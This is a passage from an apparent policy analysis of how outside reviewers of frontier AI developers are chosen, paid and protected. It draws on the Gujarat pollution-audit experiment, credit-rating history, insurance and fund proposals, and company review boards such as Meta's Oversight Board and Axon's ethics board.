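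The Forum also worries about the quality of reviews. Outside evaluators' methods vary, and few experts combine skill in testing AI with deep knowledge of a field such as biology. Repeating a developer's tests takes time, computing power and help from the developer's staff. A poor review could delay a safe model or reassure people about a dangerous one. These are good reasons to choose reviewers carefully, but a developer that chooses its own reviewers can also reject one for being too thorough.

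Developers also have a legal reason for caution. A reviewer's written warning could become evidence in a later lawsuit, and a company might fear that a court would give too much weight to a tentative finding. This concern is reasonable, but the resulting caution can also protect misconduct. Bucknall and colleagues note that secrecy about training data can help a developer defend itself against copyright claims.

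Most of these arguments support strict rules for handling secrets, but they give much less support to letting the developer choose what reviewers ask or edit their conclusions. Other industries already give auditors accounts that expire automatically, have them read documents in supervised rooms and log which files they open. Charnock and colleagues think these measures could probably deal with most of the risk, although companies would need staff to run them.

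Kalkar and colleagues would have third parties decide on reviewers' requests. The body that licenses reviewers would check their security and judge whether their requests were proportionate. A developer that objected to a request would have to propose an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. If evidence was still missing, the reviewer could issue a finding of "insufficient evidence", so that a developer could not pass by withholding documents.

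An arbitrator would also protect developers. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly drafted requirement for outside evaluation could reverse the imbalance in bargaining power and seriously compromise the security of models. If a company could not release a product without a reviewer's approval, the reviewer could demand access that it did not need. However, an arbitrator would need much the same rare expertise as the reviewers.

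### What strengthens a reviewer

A developer cannot publish all its evidence, so it needs approval from an outside reviewer that the public will believe. Such reviewers are scarce, and their approval is valuable only because they might withhold it. A developer that pressures a reviewer too hard therefore makes that approval less valuable. This gives reviewers some protection, but it is weaker if customers and politicians can't tell a demanding reviewer from a compliant one with a famous name.

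Reviewers can refuse bad terms or resign publicly, as members of some company-created boards have done. Refusing or resigning hurts the developer only if people hear about it. A reviewer that signs a confidentiality agreement before negotiating may be unable to explain why it left, and the developer can quietly approach someone else. The right to speak about a failed review is therefore worth securing early. METR obtained a version of this right in its recent work on Anthropic's assessment of AI-automated research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

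An accident makes a developer's own assurances less valuable and an outsider's more valuable. OpenAI asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Apollo Research argued that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Kalkar and colleagues say mounting public and political pressure led to the September 2026 pledges of employee-like access. In terms of the bargaining example, the incidents left developers worse off without a deal. The gap between OpenAI's pledge and its November agreements suggests that this effect may not last.

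If every credible reviewer insists on the same minimum terms, a developer gains less by looking for a more lenient one. AEF-1, the evaluators' standard for working conditions, could provide those terms. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out what the group thinks evaluators inside companies need, and warns that their work may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if decision-makers ignore their findings. Government institutes are also working on standards, and UK AISI reports that their international network has completed its first best-practice guidance for outside evaluators.

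Shared terms also save time because reviewers and developers have less to negotiate. But a standard that reviewers adopt voluntarily gives them little leverage if a large consulting firm will accept less access. The standard would be much stronger if regulators or insurers refused to accept reviews that did not meet it.

A safe harbour is a promise that researchers who test a system in good faith and follow certain rules will not face legal action or lose their accounts. Security researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software already have some protection of this kind. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates called for a similar arrangement for AI.

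Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) summarises proposals by 34 authors, including a standard form for reporting flaws, legal language that developers could adopt, and payments for people who find problems. The standard form addresses a problem that Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, described at the 2024 workshop: when a flaw in a model also affects other companies' products, it isn't clear whom to tell.

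The security company HackerOne published a ready-made safe harbour for AI research in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. But a company's promise does not bind prosecutors. The US Justice Department has its own policy on good-faith security research, and CyberScoop reports that HackerOne had pressed the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. Geiger warned in 2024 that laws protecting people who test software security may not protect those who test for discrimination or harmful outputs.

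Safe harbours give reviewers a better fallback, because a researcher who fails to reach an agreement with the developer can still test the public product without fear of a ban. They do not give access to unreleased models, internal documents or the safeguards on a company's own AI agents. For those, the reviewer still needs the developer's consent or a law that makes consent unnecessary.

### From bargaining power to biased findings

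The bargaining example describes how two sides divide the value of an agreement. It doesn't show that a stronger developer will get favourable findings, because the developer might use all of its bargaining power to get a quick, cheap and confidential review without trying to influence the findings.

The inference holds only if several other things are true. The developer must want a favourable finding more than an accurate one. This is often plausible, but a company still deciding whether its model is safe may want to know the truth. The developer must also be able to punish the reviewer for an unwelcome result, for example by cutting off access, and the reviewer must expect this and fear it more than damage to its reputation. Finally, there must be nobody else with both the evidence and the opportunity to correct the result.

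These premises can fail even when the developer has considerable power. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic over the warning threshold, although Anthropic controlled METR's access and could redact the review. The example is limited evidence, because the two agreed on the main conclusion and the disagreement may have done Anthropic little harm. METR also has unusual advantages, including donated funds and a strong reputation. A small firm with one large client might have behaved differently.

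A developer can also bias the public record without influencing any reviewer. If it can predict which reviewers are lenient, it can choose them. The prospect of repeat business may also make reviewers more lenient over time. If the developer controls publication, it can release the favourable reports and withhold the rest. The published findings could then all be honest and still give a misleading picture overall. This works only if the developer is good at predicting results or free to suppress them, and if readers overlook what is missing.

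Restricted access also makes findings less reliable. An evaluator with too little time may miss a dangerous skill, which makes the model look safer than it is. But Charnock and colleagues point out that poor access can also lead evaluators to overestimate a danger, because they cannot repeat a test or check its context. Restricted access therefore favours the developer only if missed dangers are more common than false alarms, or if readers take a failure to find dangers as proof that there are none.

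One way to test for bias would be to give several reviewers, some who depend on the developer and some who do not, the same model and the same access, and compare their reports. The dependent reviewers would have to be unaware of the comparison, since otherwise they might be more impartial than usual.

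## Who chooses and pays the reviewer

A developer that chooses and pays its own reviewer can get lenient reviews without bribing anyone, just by rehiring the reviewers it liked. Letting companies choose and pay their own reviewers is common well beyond AI. When Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied pollution audits for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, the audited company hired its auditor directly in every audit market they knew of.

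### What repeat business is worth

Suppose a developer rehires a favourable reviewer with probability 0.9 after each review, and a critical one with probability 0.5. If the chance of another engagement is always p, the expected number of engagements, counting the first, is 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p). The favourable reviewer can expect 10 engagements and the critical one 2. At $1 million per engagement, leniency raises a reviewer's expected fees by $8 million.

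Fear of exposure might still keep the reviewer honest. But if the chance of exposure is 10%, exposure would have to cost the reviewer more than $80 million for the expected loss to outweigh the $8 million, and a small evaluator may not have that much to lose.

These figures assume that the reviewer is equally lenient in every review, cares only about expected income, and values a distant fee as much as an immediate one. They also assume that the whole fee is profit and that a reviewer who loses the client has no other work for its staff. More realistic assumptions usually make leniency less valuable. For example, if the reviewer values each engagement 10% less than the one before, leniency is worth about $3.4 million.

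The 10% chance of exposure covers the whole relationship. If the chance were instead 10% after every review, and exposure ended the relationship, a lenient reviewer could expect only about five engagements and would probably be caught eventually. A loss of about $6 million from exposure would then be enough to deter leniency. Regular checks therefore deter leniency much better than the remote possibility of a scandal.

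Random assignment removes the reviewer's financial incentive to be lenient, provided the developer can't reward the reviewer in some other way. If an outside body assigns reviewers by lot and pays a fixed fee, a reviewer's chance of future work is the same whatever it finds. Favourable and critical reviewers can both expect 2 engagements if that chance is 0.5, and 10 if it is 0.9. Because leniency brings no extra work, even a small loss from being exposed is enough to deter it.

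Without random assignment, developers can benefit even if no reviewer becomes more lenient in order to be rehired. For example, a pool might start with 50 lenient and 50 strict reviewers, all of them sincere. If lenient reviewers had about a 90% chance of being rehired each round and strict ones about 50%, then after three rounds about 36 of the lenient reviewers would still have their client, but only about 6 of the strict ones would.

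### The experiment in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that changing how auditors are chosen and paid can make audits more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and the plants hired and paid the auditors. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification over a false report.

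The safeguards did not work well. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At that price, some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state pollution regulator on a two-year experiment involving 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the existing system. The others got a new one with four changes:

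- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work;
- engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings, without warning the plant;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the rechecks.

To see how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers also rechecked some plants that had stayed in it. They found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant meeting the legal limit. For fine particles from boilers, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but the rechecks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings for this pollutant fell just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

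Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new one. The improvement therefore did not come only from more honest auditors joining the experiment.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. The reduction came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely high readings in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it, though Duflo and colleagues think the high readings were genuine.

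The researchers introduced the changes together, so nobody can tell how much random assignment achieved alone. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, since auditors reported noticeably more pollution as soon as it began. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depended on each other, because auditors could pocket a higher fee if nobody checked their work, and checks would be weak if a reputation for leniency still attracted customers.

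3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, reports that Gujarat's regulator approved a similar system in 2012 and introduced it in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither plants nor officials can choose them, and the plants pay a fixed fee. A company can therefore pay for an audit without having any say in who does it.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating is the usual example of what can go wrong when companies choose their reviewers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate the securities they wanted to sell. Kalkar and colleagues recount that a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

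The agencies might have honestly misjudged the housing market, so the collapse doesn't prove that the payment arrangement caused the bad ratings. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues summarise come closer to isolating the cause. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared how two teams within one agency judged the same kind of security, built from pools of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the difference between their judgements predicted later downgrades. The agency apparently could have rated these securities more accurately than it did.

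Strobl and Xia (2011) compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Different rating methods could explain a constant gap, but they less easily explain one that grows with the money involved. The study was not a randomised experiment, so its evidence is weaker than that from the Gujarat experiment, but credit raters, like AI reviewers, make complicated judgements about risk.

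Concern for reputation evidently did not restrain the rating agencies enough, even though a few large agencies with famous names to protect dominated the market. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to upfront payment, which stops a bank from withholding the fee after a bad rating. But an agency may still want to please the bank to win its next fee.

### What carries over to AI

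AI reviewers also depend on repeat business. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues warn in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that evaluators who need continued demand from AI companies have a reason to produce favourable assessments. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* adds that many of these organisations are small enough to become dependent on a single customer. However, qualified reviewers are scarce, so one that loses a client may quickly find other work. Reviewers therefore have less to gain from leniency, unless a reputation for severity would put off other developers too.

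Gujarat's rechecks are harder to copy. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically within about ten days, and compared the results with a numerical limit. A second evaluator could similarly repeat a test of a model's hacking skill if the developer kept the same version available. But no instrument can check whether a developer's argument about sabotage risk is sound, so a lenient judgement is harder to expose than a false pollution reading. An accuracy bonus could even do harm by rewarding reviewers for agreeing with whoever did the recheck.

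Random assignment also requires several reviewers who could do the same job. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the study. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised AI evaluators and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time staff between them, so some reviews might have only two or three qualified candidates. Reviewers also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases, although a longer assignment gives the reviewer more time to grow close to the company.

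Finally, Gujarat's regulator acted on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the plants in the study had their utilities cut off at least once. Making AI reviews more honest would probably change developers' behaviour less, since most serious findings have so far produced no adequate public response.

Brundage and colleagues had too little evidence to recommend a particular way of paying reviewers, but they wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. In November, Kalkar and colleagues still described a market in which developers chose and paid for their own evaluations.

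### A compulsory fund that assigns reviewers

Kalkar and colleagues propose something close to the Gujarat system. A law would require developers to pay into a common fund in advance, with fees that reflect the amount and difficulty of the work. One public or non-profit body would decide which reviewers are qualified. A separately governed fund administrator would then choose a reviewer for each job and pay the reviewer after each agreed stage of work. The administrator would not need to see the findings, and reviewers would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more problems.

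Reviewers would bid by submitting a plan, and the administrator would judge their expertise, security and staffing before comparing costs. If several reviewers qualified, they could take turns or compete for the job. A developer could object to a reviewer over a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but could not choose a replacement.

The proposal also sets aside money to repeat tests and investigate incidents, and neither the developer nor the original reviewer could veto this work. The work is the closest equivalent to Gujarat's rechecks, and the fund would be much weaker without it.

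Existing oversight arrangements offer partial precedents. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their products. American public companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors, but they still hire the auditors. Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust, which depends on Meta continuing to add money.

A common fund's main drawback is that it gives one administrator power over the whole market. A developer that can no longer influence individual reviewers might try to influence the administrator instead, and a poor choice of reviewers would affect every company. With few candidates, the administrator might also keep hiring the same reviewers. Kalkar and colleagues propose keeping both developers and reviewers out of the fund's governance, publishing its rules and having outsiders audit its accounts each year. Under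 their proposal, an independently selected committee with fixed terms would oversee assignments, and some of the money would go to training and new reviewers.

These precautions would make capture harder, but Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies in their plan do not yet exist or have no authority to do this work. A fund could start with routine tests, because more reviewers are qualified to run them and a second team can check the results more easily.

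### Competing private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, propose that developers choose and pay a private regulator to oversee them. Governments would set the outcomes they want and license several of these regulators to achieve them. The regulators could invent their own tests and monitoring tools and would compete for customers, but the government would hold them all to the same public goals.

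The proposal is partly a response to vague rules. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) contrasts AI regulation with Canada's safety standards for soft toys, which specify how quickly a flame may spread across the fabric, in millimetres and seconds. AI rules contain nothing as exact about fairness or human oversight. Governments hope private standards bodies will supply the details, but many of the experts on their committees work for the companies that will use the standards. *Regulatory Markets* argues that this leaves political choices to people who do not answer to the public.

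The policy analyst Dean Ball builds on this idea in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He expects AI to let small teams do much more regulatory work, and wants private bodies to experiment with new ways of governing.

But these private regulators might also compete for developers' business by being lenient. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) compares them to credit-rating agencies. The government could revoke a lenient regulator's licence, but Weil, a law professor, argues that a government able to spot leniency would already have much of the expertise it was supposed to lack.

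Checking a private regulator's results can be easier for a government than writing the rules itself. The government could, for example, compare how often each regulator's customers cause accidents. This works only for fairly common harms, because a regulator that is careless about catastrophes could have a perfect record until the first one. The threat of losing a licence may also be weak, since auditors in Gujarat could lose theirs for false reports and many filed them anyway.

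Licensing can also leave developers with a lot of choice over who reviews them. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, which campaigns for licensed verifiers, criticises an OpenAI proposal under which developers would hire their own auditors instead of using government-licensed evaluators. But according to Weil, developers would typically choose and pay the verifier under the leading licensing proposals too. Licensing can exclude the worst reviewers, but a developer may still look for the most lenient licensed reviewer.

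### Compulsory liability insurance

Weil would have liability insurers check developers, since an insurer loses money if its check is wrong. The law would require developers to carry a minimum level of liability insurance. An insurer would assess the developer's models and safeguards, using its own specialists or a hired evaluator. It would then set a premium and conditions, and keep monitoring the company. It would repeat the assessment after a major change, such as training a new frontier model or releasing its weights.

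Developers could still shop around, but leniency would cost the insurer money. If a careless assessment raises the yearly chance of a $1 billion claim by one percentage point, the insurer loses an average of $10 million a year. In the earlier example, leniency was worth only $8 million over the reviewer's whole relationship with the developer.

Insurers have paid for safety testing before. Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on many electrical products, began in 1894 with support from fire insurers that wanted to understand the risks of electricity. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this works because buyers of a dangerous product are usually among the people it would hurt, so they demand serious testing. AI can harm people who never chose to use it, which weakens pressure from customers.

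Insurers may also have more reason than individual companies to invest in safety. A blog post from the Institute for Law and AI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which protects its neighbours as well as its owner. An insurer that covers the whole street gains more from fireproofing than any one homeowner does. Similarly, an insurer that covers several AI developers might pay for research that benefits them all.

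However, insurers need information to price a risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers often cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that independent verification would have to come first, because insurers have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic AI risk. Compulsory insurance might then depend on the reviewers it was supposed to improve.

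Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had a history of losses. Insurers can charge more when they are uncertain, which gives developers a reason to provide better evidence. This is a reasonable answer for moderate losses, though an insurer competing for customers may still charge too little.

Catastrophes are a more serious problem because they can cost far more than an insurer has to lose. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. An insurer with $16 billion would bear a thousandth of such a loss, so it would have little financial reason to examine the risk carefully. Weil accepts this and would keep public oversight for the largest risks, require insurers to disclose their assessments, and possibly make all frontier developers share the cost of a disaster that one of them causes. Weil also expects the precautions that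 prevent ordinary losses, such as better containment, to make a catastrophe less likely. This is plausible for break-ins by AI agents, but less so for dangers that don't produce smaller accidents first.

### Client limits and donations

Even without a new law, reviewers can refuse to sell consulting to the companies they assess and limit how much of their income comes from each. In the repeat-business example, suppose that every $1 million review also brings the reviewer $5 million of consulting. Leniency is then worth $48 million to the reviewer instead of $8 million, and a 10% chance of exposure deters it only if exposure would cost the reviewer more than $480 million. A ban on consulting would remove $40 million of that incentive.

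A limit on income from each client is less effective, because it makes losing a client less damaging but leaves leniency profitable. In Gujarat, each audit team could take up to 15 plants a year, so a typical firm did not depend on a single client. Auditors still filed false reports, since a reputation for leniency could help them win work from any plant. Reviewers would also find strict limits hard to meet because there are so few frontier developers.

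Donations remove the fee altogether, as in METR's case. But donors have their own opinions about which risks matter, and they can stop giving. Kalkar and colleagues also think that, in fairness, companies should bear the cost of checking products they profit from. Supporters of donations can reply that a group with several donors does not have to please any one of them, and that donors can pay for work no company would commission. Thurnherr and colleagues think grants encourage experiments and let several groups repeat the same work, but bring less quality control and public accountability.

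### Payment and access

A reviewer that charges nothing may still have a reason to be lenient. Suppose access to a developer's unreleased models is worth $1 million per review to a donor-funded group, because it leads to better research and more influence. If the developer invites favourable reviewers back with probability 0.9 and critical ones with probability 0.5, leniency is again worth $8 million in future access. The developer can therefore put pressure on the group, even if the group cares more about accuracy than influence.

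Some of the proposals deal with access, but they do so through legal powers that are separate from the source of the money.

| Arrangement | Who picks the reviewer | Who pays the reviewer | If the developer refuses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-pays, with or without client limits | Developer | Developer | The review may not happen |
| Donor-funded evaluator | Evaluator and developer, by agreement | Donors | The review may not happen |
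| Private regulators | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Depends on the regulator's legal powers |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Insurer, from premiums | The insurer can charge more or refuse cover |
| Compulsory fund | Fund administrator | Fund, from developers' fees | An arbitrator decides, and the reviewer can report insufficient evidence |

If the fund or insurance were voluntary, a developer could turn away a reviewer it disliked or go without cover when an insurer asked awkward questions. In Gujarat, the law required an audit, and a plant that failed to submit one risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Even so, about 30% of the plants in the study did not submit a report in the first year, although some of them had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them.

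Plants in both halves of the experiment also knew when their auditor was coming, so they could run their pollution controls properly for the day. Random assignment and a fixed fee did not prevent this, which is one reason the rechecks were unannounced. An AI developer could similarly prepare for an assigned reviewer by choosing which records to show it.

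## Standing review boards created by companies

Members of a standing review board do not have to win a new contract for each review, which removes one reason to be lenient. But the company still writes the board's charter and usually pays its costs, so two boards with equally distinguished members can have very different amounts of power.

### What a charter has to settle

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, divide the design of such a board into five choices: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its membership, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and its resources. To judge how much power an existing board has, it helps to ask some narrower questions:

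- Who appoints the members, and who can dismiss them?
- Who decides what the board looks at?
- What information can it demand?
- Does the company have to follow its decisions?
- Can it publish without the company's permission?
- Who can abolish it or stop paying for it?

One of these rights is often of little use without another. A board that can publish anything may have nothing important to publish if it sees only what the company shows it. A board whose decisions are binding has little power if the company picks the cases. And if the company can close the board whenever it likes, members may hesitate to use the rights they have.

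### DeepMind Health's Independent Reviewers

DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, founded a health division and announced a panel of outside reviewers for it in February 2016. The division's main product was Streams, an app that alerts hospital staff to patients who may have a kidney injury. The app used patient records from the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, and many people worried about Google getting access to them.

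The nine reviewers had unusual freedom. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) reports that they signed no confidentiality agreements, chose what to investigate and could hire outside experts at the company's expense. Their only duty was to publish an annual report. Julian Huppert, who chaired the panel, recalls in *A New model for oversight of technology companies* that the company had no say in what they wrote.

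The panel used these rights to hire a security firm to examine everything from the app's code to the data centre, and it published the results in full, including some minor vulnerabilities. It also paid for a legal opinion on the patient records, and Huppert doubts that DeepMind knew which lawyers it had chosen until afterwards. The lawyers concluded that DeepMind had only processed the records on the hospital's behalf. In July 2017 Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law in supplying the records.

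The panel had less control over its own membership. Under terms agreed by 2018, its chair and a company representative would nominate new reviewers, but a DeepMind executive would make the final decision. The company also asked for five working days' notice before the panel published anything outside its annual report. Reviewers were unpaid at first but were later to receive £6,157 a year, which is probably too little for a prominent person to fear losing.

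Refusing confidentiality agreements also limited the panel's access to information. Huppert found that the panel could learn what was happening inside DeepMind Health but not some of what was happening at Alphabet, which required such agreements. This may explain why Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* describes members questioning their access to information, although Huppert remembers only patient data being off limits within DeepMind Health. A board at a frontier AI developer would face a harder version of this problem, because the developer would have good reasons to keep secret much of what the board needed to see.

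The panel ended after about two and a half years because Google closed DeepMind Health in a reorganisation. The division's research returned to DeepMind and its applied work moved to Google Health, and neither set up an equivalent panel. The reviewers' rights applied only to that division, so closing it ended their role without Google having to overrule or dismiss them.

### Google's advisory council

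Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019) reports that the council was supposed to review the company's AI projects and plans. It had eight members. According to Adams's *Google Terminates AI Ethics Council After One Week*, it would have met four times that year to make recommendations.

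One member of Google's advisory council was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Thousands of Google employees signed an open letter demanding her removal over statements they described as hostile to transgender people, gay people and immigrants. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*). Google abolished the council on 4 April, writing in a note added to *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) that the council "can't function as we wanted".

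The council lasted nine days, too short a time to show how Google would have treated its advice, but its dissolution shows why it matters who appoints the members. Google had chosen them itself, so every objection to a member was also an objection to Google. If a separate body had picked them under published criteria, Google could have referred the complaint to that body and kept the council. The employees might not have accepted this, but Google would not have had to choose between dismissing one member under pressure and dismissing all of them.

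### Axon's AI Ethics Board

Axon sells Tasers and body cameras to police forces. By 2022 its 12-member AI Ethics Board had been advising it for about four years, and members believed they had changed several decisions. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) lists Axon's choice not to put facial recognition in its products and its withdrawal of a tool for collecting data from social media.

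The board also spent more than a year studying a plan to mount Tasers on drones. It considered a small trial in which police would use a drone only where it might keep an officer from firing a gun. In spring 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against the trial. Members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they worked out what controls a responsible trial would need.

On 2 June, days after a mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced a plan to station armed drones in schools and other public places, where AI surveillance would trigger them. The board had never considered this use. Its former chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup (*Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023) that he had begged the chief executive to consult the board first, as its operating principles required.

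Nine members resigned on 6 June, including Miles Brundage, who later led *Frontier AI Auditing*. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reports that Axon halted the project at about the same time. The members had put up with Axon rejecting their advice before, and their statement makes clear that they had understood their role to be advisory. This time, however, Axon had not asked for their advice. The board could enforce its right to be consulted only by resigning.

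The halt was temporary. In April 2023 Axon wrote that it still saw opportunities to put "less-lethal" weapons on robots, and in July it bought a company that makes military and police drones. In September it told The Markup that it was still exploring the Taser drone but had nothing for sale. The resignations may have delayed the drone or made Axon more careful, though the announcement had also alarmed many people outside the company.

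Axon replaced the board in September 2022 with a council, led by an Axon executive, that advises on "a limited number of products per year". A year later, The Markup could not find any public reports from the council or a copy of its operating principles, and the old board's reports had apparently disappeared from Axon's website. The members who resigned had valued their chance to tell the public what police suppliers were planning, and nobody on the inside was doing that after they left.

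### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has much stronger protection. It reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, so it is not an AI review board, but its charter is the most developed of the four. Under that charter (Oversight Board, 2023), Meta chose the first co-chairs and then picked the other original members jointly with them. Since then, a committee of the board has selected new members, and the trustees of a separate trust formally appoint them.

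Users and Meta can both submit cases, and the board chooses which to hear. Meta must provide the information "reasonably required" to decide them. If the board rules that a post should stay up or come down, Meta must comply unless doing so would break the law. The board publishes its decisions, although members may not reveal Meta's confidential information without permission. Meta can change the charter only if majorities of both the trustees and the board agree.

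The trustees can dismiss a member for breaking the board's code of conduct, but not for a decision about content. People consulted on the original plan had worried that the company would hold this power, and Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019) explains that the charter gave it to the trust in response. Members can serve up to three terms of three years each, and the trustees oversee renewals. However, the charter does not expressly stop the trustees from declining to renew a member whose decisions they dislike.

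#### What the trust protects

Meta funds its Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't punish a ruling by taking back money it has already paid. The company, then called Facebook, committed an initial $130 million, according to *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (Facebook, 2019). The trustees spend the money on the board's staff, members and other costs. If they decide that the trust can no longer fulfil its purpose, whatever is left goes to organisations that protect free expression.

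The trust agreement published by the Oversight Board (2026) does not oblige Meta to add funds, except for some insurance premiums. The trustees may tell Meta how much the board needs, but Meta may ignore them. The trust is supposed to last indefinitely, but at $30 million a year, roughly what Meta later promised, $130 million would run out in a little over four years. To pay out $30 million a year indefinitely, a fund earning 4% a year after inflation would need $750 million.

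Meta also keeps some control over the trustees. It appoints them for an initial term of two years and then for terms of three. It can make a trustee resign, without giving a reason, in the last six months of any term and in the first twelve months of each term after the first. This means it can force out a trustee during half of a three-year term. A 2025 amendment appears to have lengthened the period at the start of a term from six months to twelve. The trustees have a legal duty to serve the trust's purpose, so they could not simply do what Meta wanted, but they approve the board's budget and its members' renewals.

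The Oversight Board's dependence on later payments from Meta has become more obvious. In 2022 the board announced that Meta had added $150 million, and in 2024 Meta promised at least $30 million a year for three years. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly, planned further cuts and might stop paying after 2028. Its sources also said Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board.

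The following month Meta agreed to provide more money, which Reuters put at $13 million. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, the board's co-chair, Carozza, welcomed it as securing the board's operations through 2028 and said Meta had promised to keep referring difficult cases. Members now know roughly when they will need Meta's goodwill again. In October the co-chairs still issued a public statement on Meta's handling of a protest group's Instagram account and of elections in Brazil (Oversight Board, 2026). But a board facing a funding decision might be more careful about which disputes it takes up with Meta.

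#### What Meta agreed to be bound by

The binding rulings of Meta's Oversight Board constrain the company only narrowly. Each ruling covers one post, along with identical posts in similar contexts where Meta finds it feasible to act, so Meta can lose many cases without changing how its business works. The board's recommendations on general policy are not binding, but Meta must consider them and report publicly on what it did.

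Meta has followed some of this advice. In 2024, for example, it agreed to change how it labels AI-generated content. But MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* also describes the board rebuking Meta in 2025 for changes to its fact-checking that Meta had been free to make.

An AI developer would find it harder than Meta to accept binding decisions, because it has no equivalent of the single posts that Meta's board rules on. Releasing a new model is a large decision that may be worth billions of dollars. A developer might let an outside board make binding rulings on narrower questions, such as whether the company had followed its own safety policy or left something important out of a public report. Even this would concede more than Meta did, because a ruling against the developer could delay a release.

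### Boards at frontier developers

The standing councils that frontier developers have described publicly are much weaker than Meta's. The clearest recent example is OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. OpenAI announced the council's eight members on 14 October 2025. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says their role is to advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* adds that the council advises on products, research and policy, but that "OpenAI remains accountable for the choices we make".

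OpenAI chose the members of its well-being council and had already been consulting many of them informally. These advisers knew the products and could be useful immediately. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* reports that they had already commented on the notifications in ChatGPT's parental controls. But a company is unlikely to invite someone whose informal advice it strongly disliked. The council also deals with users' well-being, so it cannot replace a board that reviews catastrophic risks or the release of new models.

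A board set up by several companies might be harder for any one of them to abolish. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its independence will depend on the same factors as that of a single company's board, especially whether the founders can withdraw their money after a decision they dislike.

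### Resignation as a threat

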